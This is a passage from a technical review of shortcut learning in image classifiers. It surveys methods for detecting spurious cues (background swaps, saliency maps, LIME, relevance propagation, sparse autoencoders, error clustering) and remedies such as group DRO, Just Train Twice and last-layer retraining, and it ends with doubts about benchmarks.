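Background-swapping tests usually compare only a few conditions. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) gradually varied how well objects matched their backgrounds. They removed the objects from ImageNet photographs and used a program to fill the holes under human supervision, producing 1,137 empty scenes. They then pasted in objects from 918 classes.

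To measure how far an object is from a scene's original object, they used the last layer of ordinary classifiers, which holds a list of weights for each class. For classes i and j with weight lists uᵢ and uⱼ, the distance is

d(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| |uⱼ|)

The distance between the two lists is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on the same scale, averaged them, and ranked the classes for each scene. For a photograph of a tropical bird, other birds should come early in the ranking and household objects late.

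The researchers tested 35 networks, and the accuracy of every one fell as the distance grew. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the worst-matched objects than for the best-matched. Editing is less likely to explain a steady decline than a single drop, since a pasted bird has the same rough edges as a pasted kettle. The decline also persisted when the researchers allowed for the object's size and position, how easy it was to recognise, and how visible the join was.

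In a minority of scenes, however, accuracy rose with distance. This happened more often in scenes with human surroundings than in natural ones. Averaging accuracy over all the scenes would have hidden this exception.

The distances come from classifiers much like those being tested, so the argument could be circular. The decline reappeared when Bersch and colleagues took their distances from networks that had first learned from pictures without labels, but distances based on word meanings gave differently shaped curves. The result therefore applies to pairs that are dissimilar by a classifier's measure, which aren't necessarily the pairs that would look odd to a person.

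A program that fills the holes may put back the object that the researchers wanted to remove, a risk that Xiao and colleagues had deliberately avoided. If the program has learned from photographs, it might fill a gap in a flower with an insect, because insects often sit there.

### Changing how strongly a network encodes the cue

Some cues can't be cut out of a picture. A patient's age, for example, affects the whole chest X-ray. It may also be legitimate evidence, because many diseases become more common with age. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) changed the network instead of the picture. Their method requires retraining the classifier many times, so it is not a closed-box test.

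They began with a network that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and added a second output that predicts the patient's age. During training, they varied how much errors in the age prediction changed the layers that both outputs share. A positive setting makes those layers carry more information about age, and a negative setting removes that information. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.

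Brown and colleagues measured how much each network encoded age by freezing its layers and training a simple predictor to read the patient's age from them. The best possible error was about 6.4 years, from a network trained only to predict age, while always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years. They measured unfairness by how steeply the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with the patient's age. They take a negative correlation between age error and unfairness as the sign of a shortcut, because it means that networks that encode age less also treat ages more equally.

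To check the method, they strengthened the link between age and effusion by dropping some training images, and removed it by dropping others. They also tried the method on a classifier that detects acne.

| Training pictures | Difference in average age, with and without the condition | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
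| Effusion, link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Effusion, link removed | close to 0 | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 (p = 0.075) |

The effusion results were what one would expect if the method works. They also show that finding a cue encoded in a network does not prove that the network relies on it. Among networks that predicted age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by about 1.6% per decade of age when the link was absent and by 47% per decade when it was strong. The average AUC was 0.901 with the stronger link and 0.882 with the original images, so an ordinary test would again have ranked the wrong network higher.

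The skin classifier encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients, yet Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not the main reason. Acne may look different in older people, or the training set may have had too few examples. If they are right, comparing accuracy by group could mistake this kind of gap for a shortcut. The acne result is better read as inconclusive, though, because its value of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they count as a shortcut for effusion, and the two differ mainly in falling on opposite sides of the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Brown and colleagues also say that the method detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure how much harm it does.

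### Cues that nobody suspects

People use what they know of the world to decide which shortcuts to test for. Steinmann and colleagues note that such knowledge can help to separate relevant features from spurious ones. Brown and colleagues needed the patients' ages and a reason to ask about age. Xiao and colleagues suspected the background, and Geirhos and colleagues suspected texture. None of their tests would have revealed the reversed X-rays that Zech and colleagues came across at Mount Sinai.

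Testing on new photographs depends least on guessing the cue correctly, because a classifier can fail on them whatever cue it was using. The collectors still have to decide what to vary, and the test misses any cue that stays the same in the new photographs. A failure also doesn't identify the cue. If Dietterich's students had photographed new insects in random order, his classifier would probably have failed, but its score, unlike the saliency map, would not have shown that it was using the bubbles.

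## Detecting shortcuts by inspecting what the classifier uses

A saliency map revealed that a classifier trained on Dietterich's insect photographs was relying on bubbles in the images, which nobody had thought to test for. Saliency maps can point to unexpected cues like this, but a person still has to look at the highlighted region and recognise that it shouldn't affect the classification.

### Hiding patches with LIME

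Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs the classifier's answers but not its weights. To explain why a classifier labels a picture "wolf", the program works as follows:

1. It divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the picture, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the probability of "wolf" that the classifier gives for each copy.
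3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a simple model that adds up one number for each visible patch. It chooses the numbers that minimise Σ weight × (classifier's probability − simple model's prediction)², and allows only a few patches, such as ten, to count.
5. It shows the patches whose numbers favour "wolf".

Suppose a picture has only two patches, the snow and the animal. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when both are visible, 0.8 when only the snow is visible, 0.2 when only the animal is visible, and 0.1 when both are greyed out. The simple model 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × animal, where each variable is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is greyed out, reproduces all four probabilities, so the snow counts seven times as much as the animal.

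The fit is worse when the effects of the patches don't simply add together. If either patch were enough by itself, the probability would stay at 0.9 until both were grey. With the four copies weighted equally, the best simple model would then give each patch 0.4 and be off by 0.2 on every copy. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that users can detect it from the size of the errors. They add that LIME can't explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", since the tint isn't in any particular patch. The sunshine in the tank story might be hard to find for the same reason.

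"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether LIME's explanations match what a classifier does, using text classifiers simple enough for anyone to see which words they used. LIME found more than 90% of those words in reviews of books and DVDs. That is a good rate, but it may not carry over to patches of an image.

### The huskies and the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people notice a shortcut, and deliberately built a bad classifier for the test. They picked 20 training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple linear classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise.

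The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them right. The classifier got a husky in snow and a wolf without snow wrong. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures.

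| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half of the students had suspected the snow before seeing any explanation, perhaps because the classifier's two mistakes suggested it. The explanations probably helped the others, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without them, so the study can't show how much of the change came from LIME. The study also tested only one cue, which was easy to see and lay outside the animal.

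The researchers set up the failure deliberately, so the study isn't evidence that ordinary networks confuse huskies with wolves. Later accounts often leave this out, just as retellings of the tank story left out the word "legend". For example, a later paper on explanations, discussed below, cites the study as showing that an Inception network relied on snow.

### Relevance propagation and the horse tag

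Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a cue that nobody had planted. It was in PASCAL VOC 2007, a research collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that does need the weights. It starts with the score for a label and passes it back through the layers. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

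Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / total contribution to unit j) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the share of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has a share of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes 4 and 2 back to the units that made them. At the end every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the original score. Colouring the pixels by share gives the map.

The researchers compared a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in each area of the picture and applies a linear rule to the summary. The two scored almost the same on horses in the ordinary test, with 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6 for the network, where 100 is a perfect ranking. But the network's map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map marked the lower left corner, where about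 one horse picture in five had a tag naming the source of the photograph.

Only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag, it no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it classified the picture as "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output. These edits are better evidence than the maps because they changed only the suspected cue. But the researchers used the map to decide what to edit, after the tag had gone unnoticed in a widely used collection for almost a decade.

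Lapuschkin and colleagues think the neural network ignored the tag because it had already learned from ImageNet what similar animals, such as zebras, look like. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the classifiers also differed in design and the neural network was further trained on the 2012 edition of the collection instead of the 2007 one.

Inspecting thousands of maps by hand takes too long, so the researchers added a clustering step called spectral relevance analysis. It shrinks all the maps for a class to the same size, groups similar ones, and shows a person the clearly distinct groups. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse class, it produced four groups. Maps in the first marked a horse and rider, and maps in the second marked hurdles and other riding surroundings. Maps in the last two marked the tag, one group for portrait images and the other for landscape.

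Clustering also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at their borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had previously looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this.

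The program can't determine which groups are faults. The researchers decided that relying on the tag was a fault, and few people would dispute that. The hurdles are a less clear case, because they aren't part of a horse but are reasonable evidence of one at a riding competition.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. A map that reflects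 what the network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

The simplest maps, gradient maps, colour each pixel by how much a tiny change to it would alter the score. These changed in both tests, as did those from GradCAM, which marks coarser regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp is a variant of the gradient map that drops negative signals as they pass back through the network. Its pictures are cleaner, but they hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues compare it to an edge detector, a program that would trace a bird's outline without using any network.

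Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank, the bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the pixels marked as counting for or against the label no longer bore any relation to those in the original map. Someone judging the map by eye could have mistaken it for a real explanation.

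Two replies defend the maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the pictures made the first test misleading. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, an untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit, and its maps will agree with the trained network's even if the method is sound. They made new tasks for which they knew the right map. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps marked only the espresso, with Guided BackProp as well as with plain gradients, while an untrained network's maps marked both objects. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a useful map must depend on the network, but they think the first test is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

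*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) is the other reply. Five of its six authors had also worked on the horse study. The paper proves that random noise does very well on the test, because one noisy map doesn't resemble the next whatever happens to the weights. It also argues that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't respond to it either.

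Binder and colleagues compared the methods by blurring the regions each map marked and measuring how far the classifier's score fell. Guided BackProp and several forms of relevance propagation did much better than gradient maps. But an edge detector might also do well on this test, since blurring outlines would probably lower most classifiers' scores. Neither kind of test directly measures whether a map will reveal a shortcut.

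### Planted cues

A more direct test is to plant a cue, confirm that the network relies on it, and see whether the explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to pictures it had assigned to other classes switched more than 85% of its answers to the cue's class, and as normal if no cue switched 10% or more.

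The ideal map for a faulty network marks only the cue. The researchers scored how closely real maps resembled this ideal. Scores of 0.2–0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. For a normal network, a high score is a false alarm, because the map marks a tag that the network doesn't use. SmoothGrad, listed in the table, averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a picture.

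| Pictures with the tag | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, faulty network | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, faulty network | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, normal network | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, faulty network | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

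The maps found the tag when it was there, and Guided BackProp, which had failed the 2018 test, found it best. But the maps also marked the tag in networks that ignored it. On the dog pictures, the maps scored nearly the same for both kinds of network, and plain gradients scored higher for the networks that ignored the tag. A marked tag is therefore a reason to try removing the tag, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, but it doesn't prove that the network uses a shortcut. None of the map methods was reliable for the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

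Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at pictures without one. To imitate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and normal networks on untagged pictures, and they conclude that the maps would not have alerted anyone. Their figures are less clear-cut. For every method except Guided BackProp, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, mostly weak by their own scale, so the maps of the two networks did differ. But a user who has only the faulty network can't make the comparison, and a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes up this kind of comparison and argues that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown cues after all.

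The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. One ranks the training pictures by their influence on an answer. The other, called TCAV, measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user defines with examples. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the faulty networks looked like normal ones.

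In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Those who saw only the faulty classifier's answers gave it a median rating of 4. Those who saw an explanation, whether from TCAV, SmoothGrad or ranked training pictures, gave it a median of 3 when the researchers had not warned them about accidental cues. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV but stayed at 3 for the other two. Explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the classifier.

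This effect is much weaker than the one in the husky study, but the two aren't directly comparable. This study didn't test LIME, and the husky students all had training in machine learning. The husky researchers had also asked them how the classifier told the animals apart, which prompts people to think of possible cues. The horse tag and the insects' bubbles were also favourable cases, because both cues were visible, lay apart from the object, and appeared in the pictures that the researchers examined. Nobody knows how many other shortcuts people have overlooked in maps, so we can't calculate a hit rate from these cases.

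### Looking at single features inside the network

Researchers can also find unsuspected cues by examining the network's internal activations. A late layer turns each picture into a list of numbers, and each number, or combination of numbers, may respond to something recognisable. They can collect the pictures that produce the strongest response and see what those pictures have in common.

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) inspected the features classifiers use on a large scale, employing paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and produced a set of ImageNet pictures with labels for core and spurious visual features. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a set of numbers varies together, to break a network's response into components that people can inspect. They then confirmed that a harmful cue was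 enough to trigger the class by itself, and built Spurious ImageNet, a collection anyone can use to test an ImageNet classifier. Because there are 1,000 possible labels, a classifier that repeatedly picks the one associated with the cue is unlikely to be doing so by chance.

Recent work often uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's numbers from a large set of units, most of which stay off for any one picture. Each unit then tends to respond to one thing, which makes it easier to interpret than the original numbers. *BlueGlass* (2025) applied this to Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects in pictures, and examined the 64 strongest responses of each unit. One unit responded to hands. In some of these pictures, Grounding DINO had predicted knives and mobile phones even though the object was missing or hard to make out.

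*BlueGlass* looks inside the network, whereas *ConceptScope* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to examine the dataset. It sorts the concepts in each class into target, context and bias, and it finds the background bias in Waterbirds as well as previously unrecorded biases in ImageNet, such as objects that often appear together. This shows which shortcuts are available to a classifier, but not whether a particular classifier has learned them. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) starts with a known cue rather than searching for unknown ones. It divides the training pictures by whether the cue is present, then selects the units that respond more strongly when it is.

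Vision-language models can be used to name the cues a classifier relies on. *CUBIC* (2025) uses one to measure how far the presence of a concept shifts an image's internal representation towards or away from the boundary between two labels. It needs neither a list of suspected biases nor examples of the classifier's mistakes. However, vision-language models can also rely on spurious cues. In one experiment in *SpurLens* (2025), simple classifiers trained on the output of a vision-language model's image encoder made far more errors when the usual cue was missing, though the effect varied considerably between classes.

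### Grouping the mistakes

Researchers can also start from the pictures that a classifier gets wrong. *Domino* (2022) represents each picture with a vision-language model, groups similar pictures on which the classifier makes similar errors, and describes each group in words. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) introduces a simpler method, Bias-to-Text, which writes captions for the misclassified pictures and picks out the words that keep appearing. It recovered the backgrounds in Waterbirds and found a link between "bee" and "flower" in ImageNet.

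Both methods depend on the classifier making mistakes. In a held-out test with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, one picture in twenty would have the unusual background, so a classifier that relied on the background would make errors for the methods to group. In the tank story, the weather matched the label in every held-out picture, so there would have been no errors to examine.

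To produce the descriptions, *HiBug2* (2025) has GPT-4 tag each picture with a long list of attributes, including some that seem pointless, such as whether anything man-made is visible. That attribute showed that BLIP, a vision-language model, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence. GPT-4 sometimes tags pictures wrongly, though *HiBug2* argues that a few errors hardly affect the averages. *CB-SLICE* (2026) objects to relying on an outside language model for explanations. It instead uses classifiers that first predict named concepts and then choose the label from them, so the descriptions consist of concepts the classifier used. However, the classifier has to be built this way from the start.

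Reported hit rates for such methods need care. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), researchers mostly use a measure called precision at k. They take a known group of errors and the k pictures that the method ranks as most typical of it:

precision at k = (how many of the k pictures belong to the known group) / k

If 9 of the top 10 belong, the score is 0.9. The measure barely reflects false alarms, because a method could propose that group along with 20 meaningless ones and still score 0.9. It also excludes cues that nobody has recorded. *GH-ESD* notes that recall, the share of known groups that a method finds, depends on how closely a proposed group must match a known one to count.

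### Who decides that a cue is accidental

In the older methods, a person decides whether a signal is spurious. The graduate students judged the snow, and Mechanical Turk workers helped label ImageNet features. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) say that this decision ultimately takes expertise in the subject. For example, it takes some medical knowledge to be sure that a hospital tag is irrelevant to a child's bones.

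Several newer methods replace this judgement with a rule. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes patches from a picture one at a time and treats it as a sign of a spurious correlation if the patches that matter lie outside the box around the object. The rule would catch the horse tag, but it would also flag the use of a hurdle and could miss pen marks on a mole. People had to decide beforehand which object the picture was about and where to draw the box.

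*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) claims to discover spurious correlations without human annotation, and gives examples for the ImageNet classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". It defines them as features that the model relies on but that rarely occur with the class in an "unbiased environment". This definition is close to the practical test of whether a correlation will hold where the classifier is used. But the program can only count how often features and classes occur together in the images it receives, so its results depend on what the person choosing those images considers unbiased.

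A third option is to use another model to judge the concepts a classifier relies on. *From What to How* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find the concepts behind CLIP's answers, then uses a smaller version of CLIP to measure how well each one fits the expected meaning of the label. The method flagged red backgrounds in melanoma detection. The paper acknowledges that spurious correlations may affect the smaller model too. If that model had also learned to associate bees with flowers, it might rate a flower as good evidence of a bee.

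## Removing shortcuts, and the human knowledge each remedy needs

Once someone has decided that a cue is accidental, researchers can try to stop a classifier from relying on it by changing the pictures, the training or the finished network. Several of these remedies raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to about 90%. Nearly all of the remedies use information that the pictures and labels don't contain, ranging from a habit of shuffling boxes to a background label for every picture.

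### Changing the pictures

Randomising data collection requires the least human knowledge, because it also breaks links that nobody has thought of, such as the one between Dietterich's insects and the bubbles. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) measured how much breaking a link helps. They generated versions of the Waterbirds training set in which bird and background matched at different rates, and trained a ResNet50 on each. The table gives worst-group accuracy on two kinds of test picture.

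| Training pictures | Tested on birds with backgrounds | Tested on birds against plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds against plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Varying the background worked much better than deleting it. A network that has never seen a background presumably hasn't learned to disregard one.

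Kirichenko and colleagues could balance the backgrounds because they were pasting them in. In ordinary photographs, researchers can still randomise some cues afterwards. Stojnić and colleagues did this by recompressing ImageNet-1k with randomly chosen JPEG settings, which required knowing that compression might be a cue. A network trained on the recompressed images encoded less about compression than one trained on the original files.

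Augmentation applies the same idea to several properties at once. Each time a picture is used in training, the program randomly changes its colour, brightness or sharpness, which makes the original value a less reliable cue. In tests by Stojnić and colleagues, adding blur made a ResNet50 noticeably less sensitive to compression and resizing, but hardly less so to the camera. Combining blur, colour changes and conversion to grey greatly reduced both kinds of sensitivity, without anyone having to record which camera took each picture.

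A person has to decide which changes to an image leave its label true. Converting a photo to grey leaves a zebra recognisable, but may hide whether a tomato is ripe. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) treat such choices as prior knowledge in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. When testing on handwritten digits rotated by various angles, they did not let any method rotate its training images, because that would have shown it the kind of variation it was being tested on.

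Someone with group labels can also discard pictures until every group is the same size. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested whether existing methods for choosing a small, informative part of a dataset would have a similar effect without group labels. They used ten datasets and five measures of how difficult or unusual a picture is. Choosing difficult pictures sometimes weakened the link between cue and label, but this did not reliably make the classifier more robust.

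### Changing what training minimises

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, so the 56 waterbirds on land count for very little. Group-balanced sampling draws pictures from each group equally often. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, considers only the group that is doing worst. It looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

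where the sum runs over the n_g training pictures in group g. The three goals can favour different rules. Suppose that a network could learn any of three rules, with these losses on the Waterbirds groups:

| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
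| Average over all pictures | **0.02** | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Average over the four groups | 0.20 | **0.09** | 0.10 |
| Highest group | 0.40 | 0.24 | **0.10** |

Ordinary training would favour rule A, which depends heavily on the background. Balanced sampling would favour rule B and group DRO rule C.

In group DRO, the training program keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and multiplies each picture's effect on the network by its group's weight. Sagawa and colleagues compared the three approaches on Waterbirds after searching for good settings for each. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with balanced sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 95.1% with balanced sampling and 93.5% with group DRO.

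Group DRO reached only 76.9% worst-group accuracy with standard settings, because the network memorised every training picture, leaving no worst group to improve. A strong penalty on large weights prevented this and raised accuracy to 84.6%. Sagawa and colleagues then added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size, since a network is more likely to memorise a small group than to learn a rule for it. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the waterbirds on land and only 0.03 for the landbirds on land, so training keeps working on the smaller group. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

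Balanced sampling and group DRO need a background label for every training picture, and worst-group accuracy needs one for every test picture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several correction methods, all but one of which need group labels. A watermark is either present or absent, but the study found no natural way to divide pictures by background colour or object size, so it assigned those labels arbitrarily.

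That study also considers only one cue at a time. Covering many cues would quickly leave too few images in each group. Ten cues with two values each, combined with two labels, make 2,048 groups, so the Waterbirds training set would average just over two images per group.

### Mistakes as a substitute for group labels

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a network's early mistakes to avoid labelling the training set. They stop training the network after it has learned the shortcut but before it has memorised the exceptions. They then collect the training pictures it gets wrong and train a second network on a set that repeats those pictures many times.

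On Waterbirds, the mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO. Replacing each repeated picture with another from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the benefit came from the mix of groups rather than the particular pictures.

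The method still needs some group labels, because its results depend on how long the first network trains and how often the second trains on the first one's mistakes. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a separate set of labelled pictures. Choosing the settings by average accuracy instead gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.5%. The labelled set could be small, since 119 pictures were enough to reach a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, though half as many gave 76.0%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone must know about the spurious correlation to define the groups, and that this may be hard in real applications.

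### Correcting a trained network

The last layer of a network turns the numbers computed by the earlier layers into a score for each label. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet50 in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one fitted to a small set of pictures, with equal numbers from each group. They took this set from the labelled pictures that other methods use only to choose settings. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

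A new last layer can only reweight numbers that the network already computes, so the earlier layers must have encoded the bird as well as the background. Their tests also support this. The network whose training backgrounds always matched the bird scored 38.4% on its worst group with backgrounds and 94.0% when the birds were shown against plain grey.

However, the network had trained on ImageNet before it saw any Waterbirds pictures, and may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on two-part pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. Each picture had a simple digit at the top and the target cue below it, which was another digit, a garment or a vehicle. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. Training a new last layer recovered the target cue with high accuracy for digits and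 garments, but not for vehicles. When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the pictures, it recovered all three.

A network that does not use the target cue has often encoded it anyway. The vehicles are an exception, and they are relevant to the tank story because there too the accidental cue matched the labels perfectly and the target was complex.

Retraining the last layer did less to reduce reliance on texture. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted pictures, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained on such pictures from the start. The retrained network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1%.

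Stojnić and colleagues corrected trained networks without group labels for the subjects. They added one layer to the end of each network and trained it to hide the JPEG setting from a second program that was being trained to detect it. This also made the networks less sensitive to resizing and the camera. The method still needed a JPEG label for every picture, which they created by recompressing the pictures.

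Chatbots that accept images can also rely on backgrounds, and may report an object that isn't there because such scenes usually contain one. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a way to remove such links. It divides examples into a set to retain and a set to forget, and then trains a small part of the model to minimise

loss on the retain set + λ × loss on the forget set

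The second term is low when the model no longer gives the unwanted answers, and λ sets how much this counts. The paper builds the two sets in three ways:

- It uses outlines of the objects to separate each picture into the object, which it retains, and the background, which it forgets.
- It asks the model whether an object is present and compares the answers with human annotations. Correct answers go into the retain set and wrong ones into the forget set.
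- It has a language model propose cues that often accompany the object, and a detector finds them. Pictures of the object without the cue go into the retain set, and pictures of the cue without the object go into the forget set.

The paper reports fewer such errors in three chatbot models and CLIP, with overall performance steady or better in most tests. The first two methods need outlines or annotations. In the third, a language model proposes the cues instead of a person, but someone still has to name the object. All three also assume the background should count for almost nothing, although it can be legitimate evidence when an object is partly hidden.

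### Doubts about the benchmarks

The reported gains are hard to compare between papers. The original group DRO paper reports 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but a later comparison in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reports 84.8%. Results for ordinary training vary even more, so a large improvement may partly reflect a weak baseline.

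Bell and colleagues also found that benchmarks disagree about which method is best. In published results for 22 methods, the best one on Waterbirds was retraining the last layer. It was second-worst on NICO++, another collection of photographs. They propose three conditions for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others in which the spurious correlation causes similar difficulty. They measure that difficulty by

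K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted network) / P(labels of the worst group | ordinary network) ]

For the reweighted network, each training picture's weight is inversely proportional to the size of its group. A high K means the reweighted network predicts the worst group's labels much better, so the spurious correlation was a large part of the problem. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.01 for the unaltered ImageNet-9 pictures.

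Waterbirds met all three conditions and ImageNet-9 met none. ImageNet-9's unaltered pictures therefore can't show which remedy works, though this does not count against Xiao and colleagues' tests, which swapped the backgrounds. Group DRO and simple resampling or reweighting were among the most consistent methods across benchmarks. Bell and colleagues suggest choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This approach gave the best result on five of eight datasets, but calculating K requires group labels.

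Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise a broader doubt about whether specialised training methods help. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven datasets. The networks trained on several collections of images and were tested on a new one, such as pictures from an unfamiliar camera trap. Ordinary training, with a modern network and augmentation, did as well as the best specialised methods. This doesn't contradict the Waterbirds results, because most of the collections in this study differ in general appearance, not in how a known cue correlates with the label. But it suggests that some reported gains came from comparing new methods with badly run ordinary training.

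They also point out that choosing a method's settings requires an assumption about the test pictures. Holding back part of every training collection assumes that the new collection will resemble the old ones. Holding back one whole collection at a time assumes that the new one will differ from the others about as much as they differ from each other. Using pictures from the new collection avoids both assumptions, but then the test data are no longer unfamiliar.

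### Two cues with interchangeable roles

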